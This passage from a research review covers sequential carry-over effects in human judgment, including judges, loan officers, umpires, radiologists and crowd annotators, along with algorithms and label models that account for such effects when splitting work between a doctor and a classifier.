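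This cost isn't modular even if her errors are independent, whereas the doctor with good and bad sessions has a modular cost despite strongly correlated errors. Testing for correlation is therefore a poor way to check whether the sum is valid. A more direct test would put the same kinds of scans in piles of different sizes, alongside different scans, and compare the average errors.

Pair terms are an approximation. They leave out effects that depend on three scans at once. They also ignore reading order, so they describe carry-over only as an average over the orders in which the doctor might read the scans. There are also many of them, since 200 scans form 19,900 pairs.

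The guarantee from Harshaw and colleagues no longer applies as stated, because its proof requires a modular cost. Part of the proof is easy to repair: the algorithm can use the cost each scan adds to the current pile instead of a fixed cost per scan. The comparison with the best possible set, OPT, is harder to repair. In that step, each scan in OPT is added separately to the algorithm's current pile, and the sum of the added costs must be no more than the cost of OPT. Positive and negative pair terms break this condition in different ways.

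### Positive pair terms

A positive pair term means that two scans make each other harder to read correctly. Suppose there are three scans, P, Q and R, and the classifier is already trained, so the gain from outsourcing a scan is the classifier's error on it. The gains are 0.36 for P and 0.35 each for Q and R. The doctor has a 5% chance of misreading each scan when she reads it alone. But P shows severe damage, and when she reads Q or R alongside it, she tends to mistake their mild damage for healthy tissue. The pair term is 0.35 for P with Q and for P with R, and zero for Q with R.

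The doctor can take two scans. In the first round the algorithm halves the gains before subtracting costs, which leaves 0.13 for P and 0.125 for either Q or R, so it takes P. Adding either Q or R would then cost 0.40 and gain 0.35, so the algorithm stops with a net gain of 0.31. Q and R together would have a net gain of 0.60, and the algorithm's net gain would be at least 0.34 if the guarantee held. The comparison in the proof fails because adding Q and R to a pile that contains P costs 0.80, while a pile of only Q and R costs 0.10.

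A better algorithm could solve this small example, but unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can have a guarantee of this form for all positive pair terms. The argument adapts one from *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (Srivastava and Teng, 2026). In a graph with a dot for each scan and a line between any two scans that interfere, finding the largest pile with no lines inside it is the maximum independent set problem. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm always comes within a constant factor of the best answer to that problem. If every scan has a gain of 1, every line has a cost of 1, and the doctor makes no errors on scans she reads alone, then removing one scan from each interfering pair never lowers the net gain. A fast algorithm guaranteed to reach a constant share of the best set's gain, minus that set's cost, would therefore also find an independent set within a constant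 factor of the largest.

Srivastava and Teng set a limit on the cost instead of subtracting it from the gain. In one of their examples, an expert labeling a batch must compare each new item with the earlier ones to stay consistent, so the time may grow faster than the number of items. Such a cost is supermodular, meaning that an item adds at least as much to the cost of a larger set as to the cost of a smaller set inside it. Positive pair terms always make the cost supermodular.

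Their greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the item with the most added gain per unit of added cost, and stops once the total cost reaches or exceeds the limit. Its guarantee depends on the curvature of the cost, which is 0 for a modular cost and approaches 1 as the interactions grow. The algorithm gets at least 1 − e^(−(1 − curvature)) of the best gain. For a cost that grows with the square of the number of items, the curvature is at most 2/3, which guarantees 28% of the best gain at up to four times the permitted cost. In the worst case, an expert with one hour available could be given four hours of work. The guarantee also requires a submodular gain, but the gain for an SVM is only weakly submodular.

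### Negative pair terms

Some scans are easier to read together. For example, a doctor can compare both eyes of one patient. Suppose the classifier has a 30% chance of error on each eye, and the doctor has a 35% chance of error on each eye if she sees only one and 10% if she sees both. The pair term is her expected number of errors when she reads the two eyes together minus the number when she reads them separately, or 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50.

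Outsourcing both eyes gives a net gain of 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The greedy algorithm evaluates one scan at a time, and the doctor is worse than the classifier on either eye alone, so it returns an empty pile with a net gain of zero. If the guarantee held, the net gain would be at least 0.18. This time the comparison in the proof fails at the start, because the two eyes add 0.35 each to an empty pile, a sum of 0.70, while the best set costs 0.20.

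When the pair terms are negative, a scan adds more to the objective if its partners are already in the pile. *Greed is Still Good* (Bai and Bilmes, 2018) studies objectives that mix this kind of benefit with diminishing returns. It shows that such problems are NP-hard to approximate to any factor in general, but that the ordinary greedy algorithm has a guarantee if the mutual benefits are limited. That guarantee and a more general bound in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) both require that adding a case never lowers the objective. The two-eye example does not meet this requirement, because outsourcing the first eye lowers the objective by 0.05.

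If the doctor alone beats an already trained classifier on every candidate scan, the requirement holds and the result of Bai and Bilmes applies. It guarantees a share of the best net gain. That share is the smallest ratio, across all scans, of a scan's net gain alone to its net gain when every other candidate is already in the pile. Suppose the classifier has a 25% chance of error on each scan, the doctor has a 15% chance when she reads it alone, and each pair in the pile saves 0.0005 errors. With 200 candidates, a scan brings a net gain of 0.10 alone and about 0.20 with the other 199, so the guaranteed share is about half. This is pessimistic for a doctor who will read only 20 scans, because the calculation includes savings from pairs with scans she will never read.

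A real session may well contain pairs of both signs, and none of these results covers that mixture. A simpler remedy for the two eyes is to treat them as one case, which the clinic either outsources or keeps. The greedy algorithm would then detect the gain of 0.40 immediately.

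## Judges, loan officers, umpires and image readers deciding case after case

To measure carry-over, researchers need to know the order in which a person decided cases. They also need to know that the cases did not follow a pattern, or be able to adjust for it. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, met these conditions in three settings: American asylum courts, an experiment with Indian loan officers, and Major League Baseball. In all three, decisions had negative autocorrelation, meaning that people were somewhat less likely to say yes after saying yes to the previous case.

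### Measuring the effect of the previous decision

The main tool is a regression of each decision on the one before it:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + controls + error.

Yₜ is 1 if decision t is a yes (asylum granted, loan approved, strike called) and 0 if it is a no. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the probability of a yes when the previous decision was a yes instead of a no. If cases arrive in random order and people decide them only on their merits, β₁ is zero.

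Differences between people can distort this estimate. Over four years in the New York asylum court, two judges granted fewer than 10% of applications, while three others granted more than 80%. Suppose two judges with grant rates of 10% and 80% decide equally many cases and ignore the previous case. In their pooled records, a grant follows 72% of grants but only 23% of denials, because most grants come from the lenient judge. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted for each judge's average on other cases and for the judge's last five decisions.

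A shift in leniency that affects a whole session pushes β₁ upwards in the same way, since a judge in a lenient mood grants several cases in a row. Adjusting for recent decisions removes some of this bias too. The coefficient therefore measures carry-over and can be negative even if decisions within a session are positively correlated overall.

Chen and colleagues also estimate the share of decisions that would have been different without the effect. If a is the overall share of yes decisions, this share is −2β₁a(1 − a). For example, loan officers on one pay scheme approved 81% of applications, and β₁ was −0.081. Their approval rate was therefore 6.6 percentage points too high after a rejection and 1.5 points too low after an approval. Weighting these differences by the shares of rejections (19%) and approvals (81%) gives about 2.5% of decisions, close to the published 2.6%.

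### Three groups of professionals

| | Asylum judges | Loan officers | Umpires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | 150,357 | 9,168 | About 1.5 million |
| Order of cases | Random assignment to judges, then order of arrival | Shuffled by the experimenters | Not random, but adjusted for each pitch's location |
| Correct answer known | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fall in the chance of a yes after a yes | 0.5 to 3.3 points | 8 points with flat pay, near zero otherwise | 0.9 to 1.5 points |
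| Share of decisions changed | 1.6% in the most affected group | 2.6% with flat pay | About 0.6% |

The asylum records cover 357 judges in 45 courthouses from 1985 to 2013. A war abroad can bring a court many strong applications in a row, so Chen and colleagues adjusted for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum. Any run of strong applications they missed would make successive decisions more alike, which would hide negative autocorrelation rather than create it.

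Across all the asylum decisions, granting one application lowered the chance of granting the next by 0.5 percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The effect was 1.1 points after Chen and colleagues excluded judges who grant or deny nearly every application of a given type, and 1.6 points if both cases also fell on the same day. It reached 3.3 points if both applicants had also come to court by the same route, either by applying themselves or after the government had moved to deport them, but that figure describes only about a sixth of the decisions. The records don't show which applicants deserved asylum, so nobody can say which of the changed decisions were wrong.

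The loan data come from an experiment that Cole, Kanz and Klapper designed to study pay. In each of 1,528 sessions, a loan officer judged six applications from a bank's files. An application counted as good if the bank had approved it and the borrower had not defaulted. The 188 officers were right 64% of the time.

With flat pay, officers earned 20 rupees for every loan they approved, good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. Approving one loan lowered their chance of approving the next by 8 percentage points, or 7 after adjusting for whether the next loan was good. The other two schemes rewarded accuracy, one of them by deducting 100 rupees for each bad loan approved, and the effect was close to zero in both. Among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions, the effect was larger, at 23 points with flat pay and about 5 points with the other schemes. The 23-point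 effect implies that 9% of these officers' flat-pay decisions changed. However, only 222 sessions used flat pay, and the 95% confidence interval for the 23-point estimate runs from about 10 to 35.

In baseball, when the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it crossed a defined zone over home plate and a ball if it didn't. During the 2008 to 2012 seasons, cameras recorded where each pitch crossed to within a square centimetre. The order of pitches isn't random, because pitchers react to the last call. After a strike they are slightly more likely to throw another, which again works against finding negative autocorrelation. Chen and colleagues compared pitches that crossed the same three-inch square and adjusted for speed, spin and the state of the game. A strike call lowered the chance that the next called pitch would be a strike by 0.9 percentage points, or by 1.5 points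 if no other pitch came between them.

Carry-over turns some wrong decisions into right ones, so the error rate rises by less than the share of decisions changed. If carry-over is equally likely to change right and wrong decisions, a formula from Chen and colleagues implies that it raised the umpires' error rate by about half a percentage point. For loan officers with flat pay, the increase is about 0.7 points, although more than 2% of their decisions changed. They were wrong on a third of the loans anyway, so many of the changes were improvements.

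The effect on particular cases can be larger than an average like this. For pitches within an inch and a half of the edge of the zone, the previous call changed the chance of a strike by 3.5 percentage points. An umpire who has just called a strike is therefore more likely to call a borderline strike a ball and less likely to call a borderline ball a strike. If a doctor behaves this way, her expected error on a borderline scan depends on which scan came before it, so c(x, y) is not a fixed number.

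### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Streaks increase the effect. Asylum judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant a case after two grants than after two denials. Umpires were 2.1 percentage points less likely to call a strike after two strikes than after two balls, for uninterrupted pitches.

Experience reduces the effect. Among asylum judges with less than eight years on the bench, granting asylum in one case lowered the chance of a grant in the next by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 among more experienced judges. The effect also shrank as individual judges gained experience, so the difference isn't only due to which judges stay in the job. It was also smaller among older and more experienced loan officers, and among those who spent longer on the current file.

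Cases close together in time seem to affect each other more, but the evidence for this is weaker. In asylum courts, the effect was about twice as large for cases on the same day as for cases on different days, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence from baseball is stronger, since an intervening pitch that needs no call clearly reduces the effect.

One decision affects the next much more when the two cases are similar. A grant lowered the next applicant's chances by 6.2 percentage points if both applicants had the same nationality, and by 2.0 points if they did not. The clarity of the current case matters even more. When a pitch was obviously a strike or a ball, the previous call changed the chance of a strike by only 0.2 points.

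### The gambler's fallacy and its rivals

Chen and colleagues think the best explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a random event becomes less likely right after it happens. People who hold this belief expect short sequences to look balanced and so underestimate how often streaks occur by chance.

The study extends a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, in which people who commit the fallacy treat chance events as draws from a small urn without replacement. Suppose a judge knows that 30% of applicants deserve asylum and thinks of them as three good cases in an urn of ten. After a good case, only two of the remaining nine are good, so she puts the chance of another at 22%. After a bad case, she puts the chance of a good one at 33%. The true probability is 30% both times. Her decision combines this expectation with the evidence in the case, so the expectation has little influence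 when the evidence is clear. This would explain the difference between borderline and obvious pitches. It would also explain the effect of experience if experienced judges learn more from the evidence, even while misunderstanding chance just as badly.

Another explanation is a contrast effect, in which people judge the current case by comparison with the last one. A fairly strong asylum claim may seem weak right after an exceptionally strong one. Under the gambler's fallacy, the person forms an expectation before seeing the case, whereas a contrast effect arises only after they see it. Records of decisions don't show what the person expected, so Chen and colleagues tested the difference indirectly by adding the quality of the previous case to the regression. If contrast were responsible, a very strong previous case should lower the chance of a yes more than a previous case that only just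 succeeded.

The test found no such pattern among judges or loan officers. In a 2015 presentation by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, the coefficient on the previous case's quality was slightly positive in both groups, while the coefficient on the previous decision stayed negative. But the quality measures were rough. For asylum cases, they were predictions from the applicant's characteristics, and the judge's decision may reflect the strength of a case better than those predictions do. In baseball, the effect was somewhat stronger after obvious calls than after borderline ones, which fits a contrast effect, and Chen and colleagues accept that they can't rule one out.

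The evidence against quotas is better. None of the three groups had an official limit on yes decisions, but people might set one for themselves. Under a quota, a yes followed by a no should have the same effect as a no followed by a yes, since both use up one place. Judges and umpires instead reacted much more to the most recent decision. In the asylum courts, the chance of a grant was 3.7 percentage points lower after a denial and then a grant than after two denials, but only 0.8 points lower after a grant and then a denial. The loan officers did not show this pattern, so the evidence against quotas is weaker for them.

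The same comparison counts against the idea that people are still learning where to set their standard. Someone estimating the right standard from recent cases would have little reason to give the last one so much weight. Umpires have even less to learn, because the rules define the strike zone.

A strike call lowered the chance of another strike by 1.8 percentage points if it was correct and by only 0.7 if it was wrong. This is evidence against the idea that umpires make up for a harsh call by favouring the team it hurt on the next pitch, since that effect should be strongest after mistakes. People may also avoid streaks because they want to look fair to others who believe in the gambler's fallacy. This could apply to judges but is unlikely for the loan officers, whose employers never saw the order of their decisions.

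### Image readers who are pulled towards the last image

Experiments on medical images have mostly found carry-over in the opposite direction, called serial dependence, in which a person sees the current image as more like the previous one than it is. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) tested for it in 13 radiologists at a radiology conference. Each radiologist completed 255 trials. In each trial, a simulated lesion, drawn as a blurred grey shape, appeared for half a second over part of a real mammogram, and the radiologist then adjusted another shape until it matched. The shapes came from a loop of 147, each slightly different from its neighbours, so the researchers could measure the size and direction of every error.

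The answers moved towards the previous lesion by about 13% of the difference between the current and previous lesions. If the previous lesion was ten steps away along the loop, the radiologist's answer was off by about 1.3 steps in that direction. Twelve of the thirteen radiologists showed the effect, and eleven students showed it to about the same extent. It occurred only when the two lesions were fairly similar and, for the radiologists, appeared near each other on the screen. The lesion two trials back had a weaker influence. As a check, Manassi and colleagues ran the same analysis with the next lesion, which the radiologist had not yet seen, and found no effect.

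The task differed greatly from routine scan reading, in which radiologists look for longer than half a second and decide whether a lesion is present or dangerous instead of reproducing its shape. *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram* later used a more realistic task and 2,940 authentic-looking artificial mammograms, and again found a pull towards earlier images.

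Ren, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments*, analysed 758,139 yes-or-no judgments of whether real photographs showed skin cancer, made by app users who were mostly medical students. The images appeared in random order. Errors were up to 4.1% more frequent when the previous image was moderately similar in how malignant it looked. The effect faded over the next few images, and by the fourth only about a fifth of it was left. It persisted even though users learned after every answer whether they had been right.

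Radiology Business describes a study in which Tourassi and colleagues tracked the gaze of ten working radiologists as they read 100 real mammograms. The radiologists' earlier diagnoses helped to predict their current ones.

### Why the direction differs

One possible reason is the time between cases. The pull that Manassi and colleagues measured lasted about ten seconds, but an asylum hearing usually takes several hours. An expectation that a denial is "due" could last through a hearing that long, while a visual after-effect could not.

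How long a person looks at one image may also affect how they see the next. Manassi and colleagues cite experiments in which people looked at images of fatty breast tissue for long enough to adapt to them, and an intermediate image then appeared denser than it was. Doctors might therefore see each scan as too similar to the last one if they only glance at the scans, but as too different if they study them. The strength of the previous image can also reverse the effect. In *Residual Information of Previous Decision Affects Evidence Accumulation in Current Decision* (2016), people judged which way dots were moving, and weak and strong motion on the previous trial had opposite effects on the next decision.

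Similarity and uncertainty are less likely to explain the difference, because they strengthen carry-over in both directions. Asylum judges reacted most when the previous applicant had the same nationality, as image readers did when the previous image was similar. Umpires reacted most when the pitch was borderline, and in *Serial dependence predicts generalization in perceptual learning*, the pull towards the previous target was strongest when the current target was hard to see.

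The direction of the effect can change within one person's work. *Latent perceptual states modulate sequential biases in dermatology judgments* fitted a model with two hidden states to more than 750,000 judgments of skin lesions. Readers were pulled towards the previous image in one state and pushed away from it in the other, where they were 14% more accurate. If a doctor switches between two such states, the effects may cancel in her average β₁, so an estimate near zero would not prove that her decisions are independent.

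### When the order of cases is not random

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined more than 1,000 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Within each session, the share of favourable rulings fell gradually from about 65% to nearly zero, then returned to about 65% after the break. Levav suggested that judges who make repeated rulings drift towards the status quo, which here meant keeping the prisoner in prison. The study could not determine whether rest or food produced the recovery.

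The order of the prisoners had also not been randomised. In a reply in the same journal, *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole in any case. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they took legal representation into account.

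That answer doesn't cover other ways the last cases before a break might differ. National Geographic noted that the judges chose when to stop, so sessions varied in length and few cases fell in the latest positions. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show how timing alone could produce much of the decline. If favourable rulings take longer, and judges avoid starting a long case shortly before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick refusals. This can happen without judges being tired or hungry, although the simulations don't rule out some effect of fatigue.

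An ordered list can also create false carry-over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each session has ten prisoners. Five have lawyers and a 60% chance of parole, and five have no lawyer and a 20% chance. The judge decides each case on its merits. If the prisoners with lawyers go first, the parole rate falls from 60% to 20% during the session and returns to 60% after the break. The judge also grants parole in 45% of the cases that follow a grant, but only 32% of those that follow a refusal. An analyst who didn't know about the lawyers would conclude that each decision influenced the next.

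Shuffling the prisoners within each session removes almost all of this gap, and the two figures become 39% and 41%. The small gap that remains has the opposite sign because exactly five of the ten prisoners in each session have lawyers. After one prisoner with a lawyer has had a hearing, only four of the remaining nine have one.

Most sessions in the loan experiment also had a fixed mix, with four good loans and two bad ones, so the chance that the next loan was good was 60% after a good loan and 80% after a bad one. An officer who classified every loan correctly would have shown strong negative autocorrelation without any bias. The real officers could barely tell good loans from bad, approving 78% of the good ones and 62% of the bad. At that level of accuracy, the fixed mix accounts for only about half a percentage point of the 8-point effect. The effect was largest when officers received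 flat pay. If they had worked out the mix and used it to guess, the effect should have been largest when accuracy paid best.

A clinic could avoid the problem by drawing each session's scans at random from a large pool, without fixing the number of diseased ones, and shuffling them. If it also records the order and later obtains the correct diagnoses, it can estimate how each scan changes the doctor's chance of error on the next.

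## Crowd workers labelling long lists of texts

Researchers who need labelled text often split it into batches and pay several online workers to label each batch. They usually shuffle the texts once, when they make the batch, so every worker on a batch sees them in the same order. If reading one text affects how a worker labels the next, the effect occurs at the same point in the list for all of these workers.

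Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for carry-over in four tasks of this kind. In the first, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. In the second, they judged which of two events happened earlier. In the third, they rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. In the fourth, they used a 100-point slider to rate how much of a sentence's meaning a machine translation had kept.

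Mathur and colleagues used the same kind of regression as Chen and colleagues, controlling for the correct answer for the current text, and β₁ is again the coefficient on the previous label. The correct answers came from experts, except in the translation task, which used the average score of at least 15 workers.

| Task | Texts per batch | Workers per batch | β₁ among the better workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
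| Does one sentence follow from another? | 20 | 10 | −0.17 |
| Which event came first? | 10 | 10 | −0.57 |
| Emotions in headlines | 10 | 10 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Quality of translations | 100 | At least 15 | +0.03 |

The first two coefficients are changes in log-odds. If a worker says yes half the time after a no, a coefficient of −0.17 means they say yes 46% of the time after a yes, and −0.57 means 36%. These results are for workers who were right at least 60% of the time. Among all workers, neither coefficient was statistically significant, possibly because some people gave the same answer to everything in a batch. Excluding only those people gave coefficients of −0.19 and −0.51. Discarding the longest runs can itself create negative autocorrelation, but the effect should be tiny here, since a worker who answers at random with even odds gives ten identical answers in only one batch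 out of 512.

In the translation task the effect had the opposite sign, with workers giving slightly higher scores after a high score. The coefficient was 0.19 among workers who failed the quality checks. Among good workers it fell from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last third, which Mathur and colleagues attribute to people learning how to use the scale. A warm-up may speed up this learning. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024) had workers start with a few carefully chosen reviews, and the workers' average error was substantially lower than with randomly chosen reviews or no warm-up.

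The headline task may have shown no effect among good workers because they gave six other ratings between one rating for anger and the next. The task was also small, with 1,000 ratings per emotion.

### Why a shared order makes errors agree

Suppose workers miss a borderline hateful tweet 30% of the time if they have just labelled another tweet hateful, and 10% otherwise. Half of the borderline tweets come after a plainly hateful tweet and half after a plainly harmless one, and every worker labels the plain ones correctly. Each worker then misses 20% of the borderline tweets.

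If two workers share an order, they both miss a given tweet with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 when it follows a hateful one and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 when it doesn't, which averages to 5%. If each worker has a separate random order, the tweet that one worker saw before it says nothing about what the other saw. The probability that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The difference grows when a majority vote decides the label:

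| Workers voting | Borderline tweets missed, shared order | Borderline tweets missed, separate orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| 15 | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the texts in a separate order. Each worker's carry-over remains as strong as before, but its effects on any one text now differ between workers, so they tend to cancel in the combined labels.

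In their translation data, averaging across workers helped little when they all saw the translations in the same order. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one with one worker per sentence, and still 0.12 higher with the average of 15 workers. Some of this gap could reflect real differences in quality, because in a single fixed order the translations after good ones may happen to be better. However, the coefficient of 0.03 is probably too low, because the average score used as the correct answer already contains any shift that the workers share.

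The bias matters most for individual texts. If the order of the translation systems is random, each system's output follows good and bad translations about equally often, so its average score over many sentences is fair. Individual sentence scores stay biased, which is a problem for anyone who trains a program on them. Mathur and colleagues also point out that someone could deliberately lower a system's score by always placing its output after a bad translation.

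Workers may agree less when each sees the texts in a different order. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three people rate 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective), each in a different random order. The correlations between their ratings were only 0.53 to 0.63. One of the three later said that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts lower. Gailit and colleagues suggest that the different orders explain part of the disagreement. A team that judges its labels by agreement alone could therefore choose a shared order, even though the combined labels would be worse.

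### Fewer hate speech labels late in the batch

Labels may also depend on a text's position in the list. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, using 3,000 tweets randomly divided into batches of 50. Each of 908 American annotators labelled one batch, saying whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Fifteen people labelled each batch, three using each of five versions of the form. One version put both questions on one screen. Two others put them on successive screens, one version for each order. The last two asked one question about all 50 tweets before asking the other.

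The share of tweets that annotators labelled as hate speech fell by about 2.8 percentage points between the first tweet and the fiftieth, from roughly 31%. The share labelled as offensive language fell by about 4.5 points, from roughly 59%. The tweets were in random order, so the share of hateful ones should be about the same at every position.

The slope was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of question and version. It was steepest for hate speech when annotators had already labelled all 50 tweets for offensive language, but when the order was reversed, neither question had a significant slope. Beck and colleagues found no pattern suggesting that earlier tweets influenced the labels of later ones, and they suggest fatigue or boredom as the main cause. They had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so the later labels could contain more missed hate speech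 or fewer false alarms.

The shared order is a problem here too. All 15 annotators of a batch saw the same tweet in each position, so only 60 different tweets appeared at any position. If the later tweets happened to be milder, the slope would look the same. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomisation could explain the slope.

Their standard errors don't allow for this, since they match a calculation that treats all 44,550 labels as independent. The variance factor for the doctor's sessions applies here, with tweets in place of sessions. If two labels of the same tweet have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the slope is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8 times as large, and the hate speech result is on the edge of statistical significance. The result for offensive language would remain significant up to a correlation of about 0.5. Labels of the same tweet could easily be that correlated,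 so the evidence for a decline is weaker than it appears from the published figures. Showing the tweets to each annotator in a different order would have separated the effect of position from the effect of the tweet.

Beck and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of the texts and thoroughly documenting how the labels were collected. Recent studies of annotator disagreement may still omit order effects. *Who and What?* (2026), which relates labels to features of the text and the annotator, lists order and batch effects among the factors it does not account for.

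### Longer runs, faster labels and less agreement

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed annotators for longer. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May. The software recorded the time of every label.

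| | Early | Late | Largest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.92 in batch 1 | 0.60 in batch 7 | From 0.82 to 0.64 between batches 4 and 5 |
| Average run of identical labels | 1.4 to 1.5 in training | 1.7 to 1.9 in batches 6 and 7 | Mostly from batch 5, in two of the three students |
| Typical time per label | About 20 seconds in training | Under 9 seconds by batch 6 | Between batches 1 and 2 |

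The timing of the fall in agreement suggests that haste didn't cause it. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and had stopped getting faster by the time agreement dropped. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

The longer runs fit the timing better. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret them as a sign that two students were labelling on autopilot. But run length also depends on how often a person uses each label. If successive labels are independent and pₖ is the share of label k, the average run length is 1/(1 − Σpₖ²). In the final dataset about 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, so independent labels would give runs of about 1.6. A student who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85 even if earlier labels had no influence on later ones.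 One could test between these explanations by shuffling each student's labels within a batch and checking whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 where the first and last labels were more than a day apart. This might mean that people's standards shift from day to day, but most of the long gaps were in the later batches, when runs were longer and exams were approaching. The students couldn't see each other's labels, though the log doesn't show whether those working at the same time were talking to each other.

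Three annotators are too few to separate these causes. All three attended the same university, so a busy week could affect them all at once. Kappa measures agreement between two people, so a change in one student's standards would lower it for two of the three pairs. Agreement might also have risen as accuracy fell, if two students had become careless in the same way.

### Checking for drift with hidden repeats

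Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having annotators relabel the same few tweets at the start of each new batch. Since the tweets stay the same, any change in their labels must come from the annotator. The check works better if annotators don't know which tweets are repeats.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats in a study of the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing. Two of the researchers, called A1 and A2, read 1,000 sentences containing the phrase and marked each use as annoying, legitimate or unsure. The sentences came from 2019 and 2026 papers, and the annotators couldn't see the year. Each annotator read the sentences in a separate random order. In each of the two batches, 40 sentences from early in the order reappeared later under new identifiers.

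A1 gave 61 of the 80 repeated texts the same label both times, and A2 did so for 67. Drift should produce more changes in one direction than the other, whereas an inconsistent annotator changes labels in both directions. A1 switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, while A2 switched to it twice and never away from it.

The repeats could have detected only a large drift. A standard test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to give a probability below 5%, and A2 made only two. Each repeat was also in the same batch as its original, so the repeats couldn't detect a change between batches. A2 called 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on another day.

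Because the sentences were in random order, all of them can be used in a second check for drift. Early and late sentences are alike on average, so a steady rise in the share marked annoying would suggest drift. A1 felt they were growing more annoyed, but their rate stayed flat after the first fifth of the sentences. A2's rate rose, but not quite enough to be statistically significant. In the study's main comparison, A1 found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying and 1.6% of the 2019 uses. Drift can't explain this difference, because sentences from both years were mixed throughout each batch.

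In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), crowd workers rated 180 words and phrases twice for how positive or negative they were, at intervals from a few minutes to a few days. They contradicted themselves more often when the interval was longer. A repeat after ten minutes may therefore miss a change that takes a day, or the worker may remember the first answer. Memory is less of a problem after a long break. When two of the annotators in the Estonian study rated 250 texts again after four months, they recognised some of the texts but did not remember the scores they had given.

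Researchers can detect a change in an annotator's standards by repeating items, but they need correct answers to tell whether the new labels are better or worse. Mou and colleagues used such answers to find image labellers whose accuracy changed during a session.

### A confusion matrix that includes the previous label

Researchers who already have labels from a shared order can't reshuffle the texts, but they can use a model that allows for carry-over. The Dawid-Skene model gives each worker one table of error rates, regardless of the worker's previous labels. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds*, replace it with a sequential confusion matrix, which has a separate table for each possible previous label. Jung, Park and Lease, in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, also drop the independence assumption, but they use a worker's past behaviour to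 predict the quality of the next label.

For the worker who misses more hateful tweets after labelling one hateful, the sequential matrix might look like this:

| True label | Worker's previous label | Chance of "hateful" | Chance of "harmless" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful | Hateful | 70% | 30% |
| Hateful | Harmless | 90% | 10% |
| Harmless | Hateful | 10% | 90% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 30% | 70% |

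If half of the tweets are hateful, this worker uses each label half the time, and an ordinary confusion matrix would show 80% accuracy on both hateful and harmless tweets. Any tweet that the worker labels hateful would then be given an 80% chance of being hateful. With the sequential matrix, the chance is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5% if the previous label was also "hateful", and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% if it was "harmless". A repeated label is stronger evidence because the worker is reluctant to repeat labels.

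In simplified form, the model estimates the true labels and the tables in alternation, as Dawid and Skene's method does, but both steps change:

1. To find the probability of each true label for a text, it uses the row of each worker's table that matches that worker's previous label.
2. To update a worker's table, it counts how often each label followed each previous label, separately for each possible true label. It also adds a small number to each count, so that a few labels can't produce extreme error rates.

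With K possible labels, an ordinary confusion matrix has K(K − 1) free parameters, because the entries in each row add up to 1. The sequential matrix has a row for each pair of true label and previous label, so it has K²(K − 1) free parameters. With two labels, each worker therefore needs 4 parameters instead of 2, and with nine labels, 648 instead of 72.

Simpson and Gurevych built the model for labelling the words in a sentence. To mark names, workers tag each word as the beginning of a name, the inside of one or outside any name. The previous label matters a lot here because an "inside" tag can't directly follow an "outside" tag. The model also uses the words themselves and the usual order of the true tags. On three datasets, it scored 77.4, 72.8 and 60.1 out of 100, compared with 75.8, 68.2 and 56.8 for the same model with ordinary confusion matrices.

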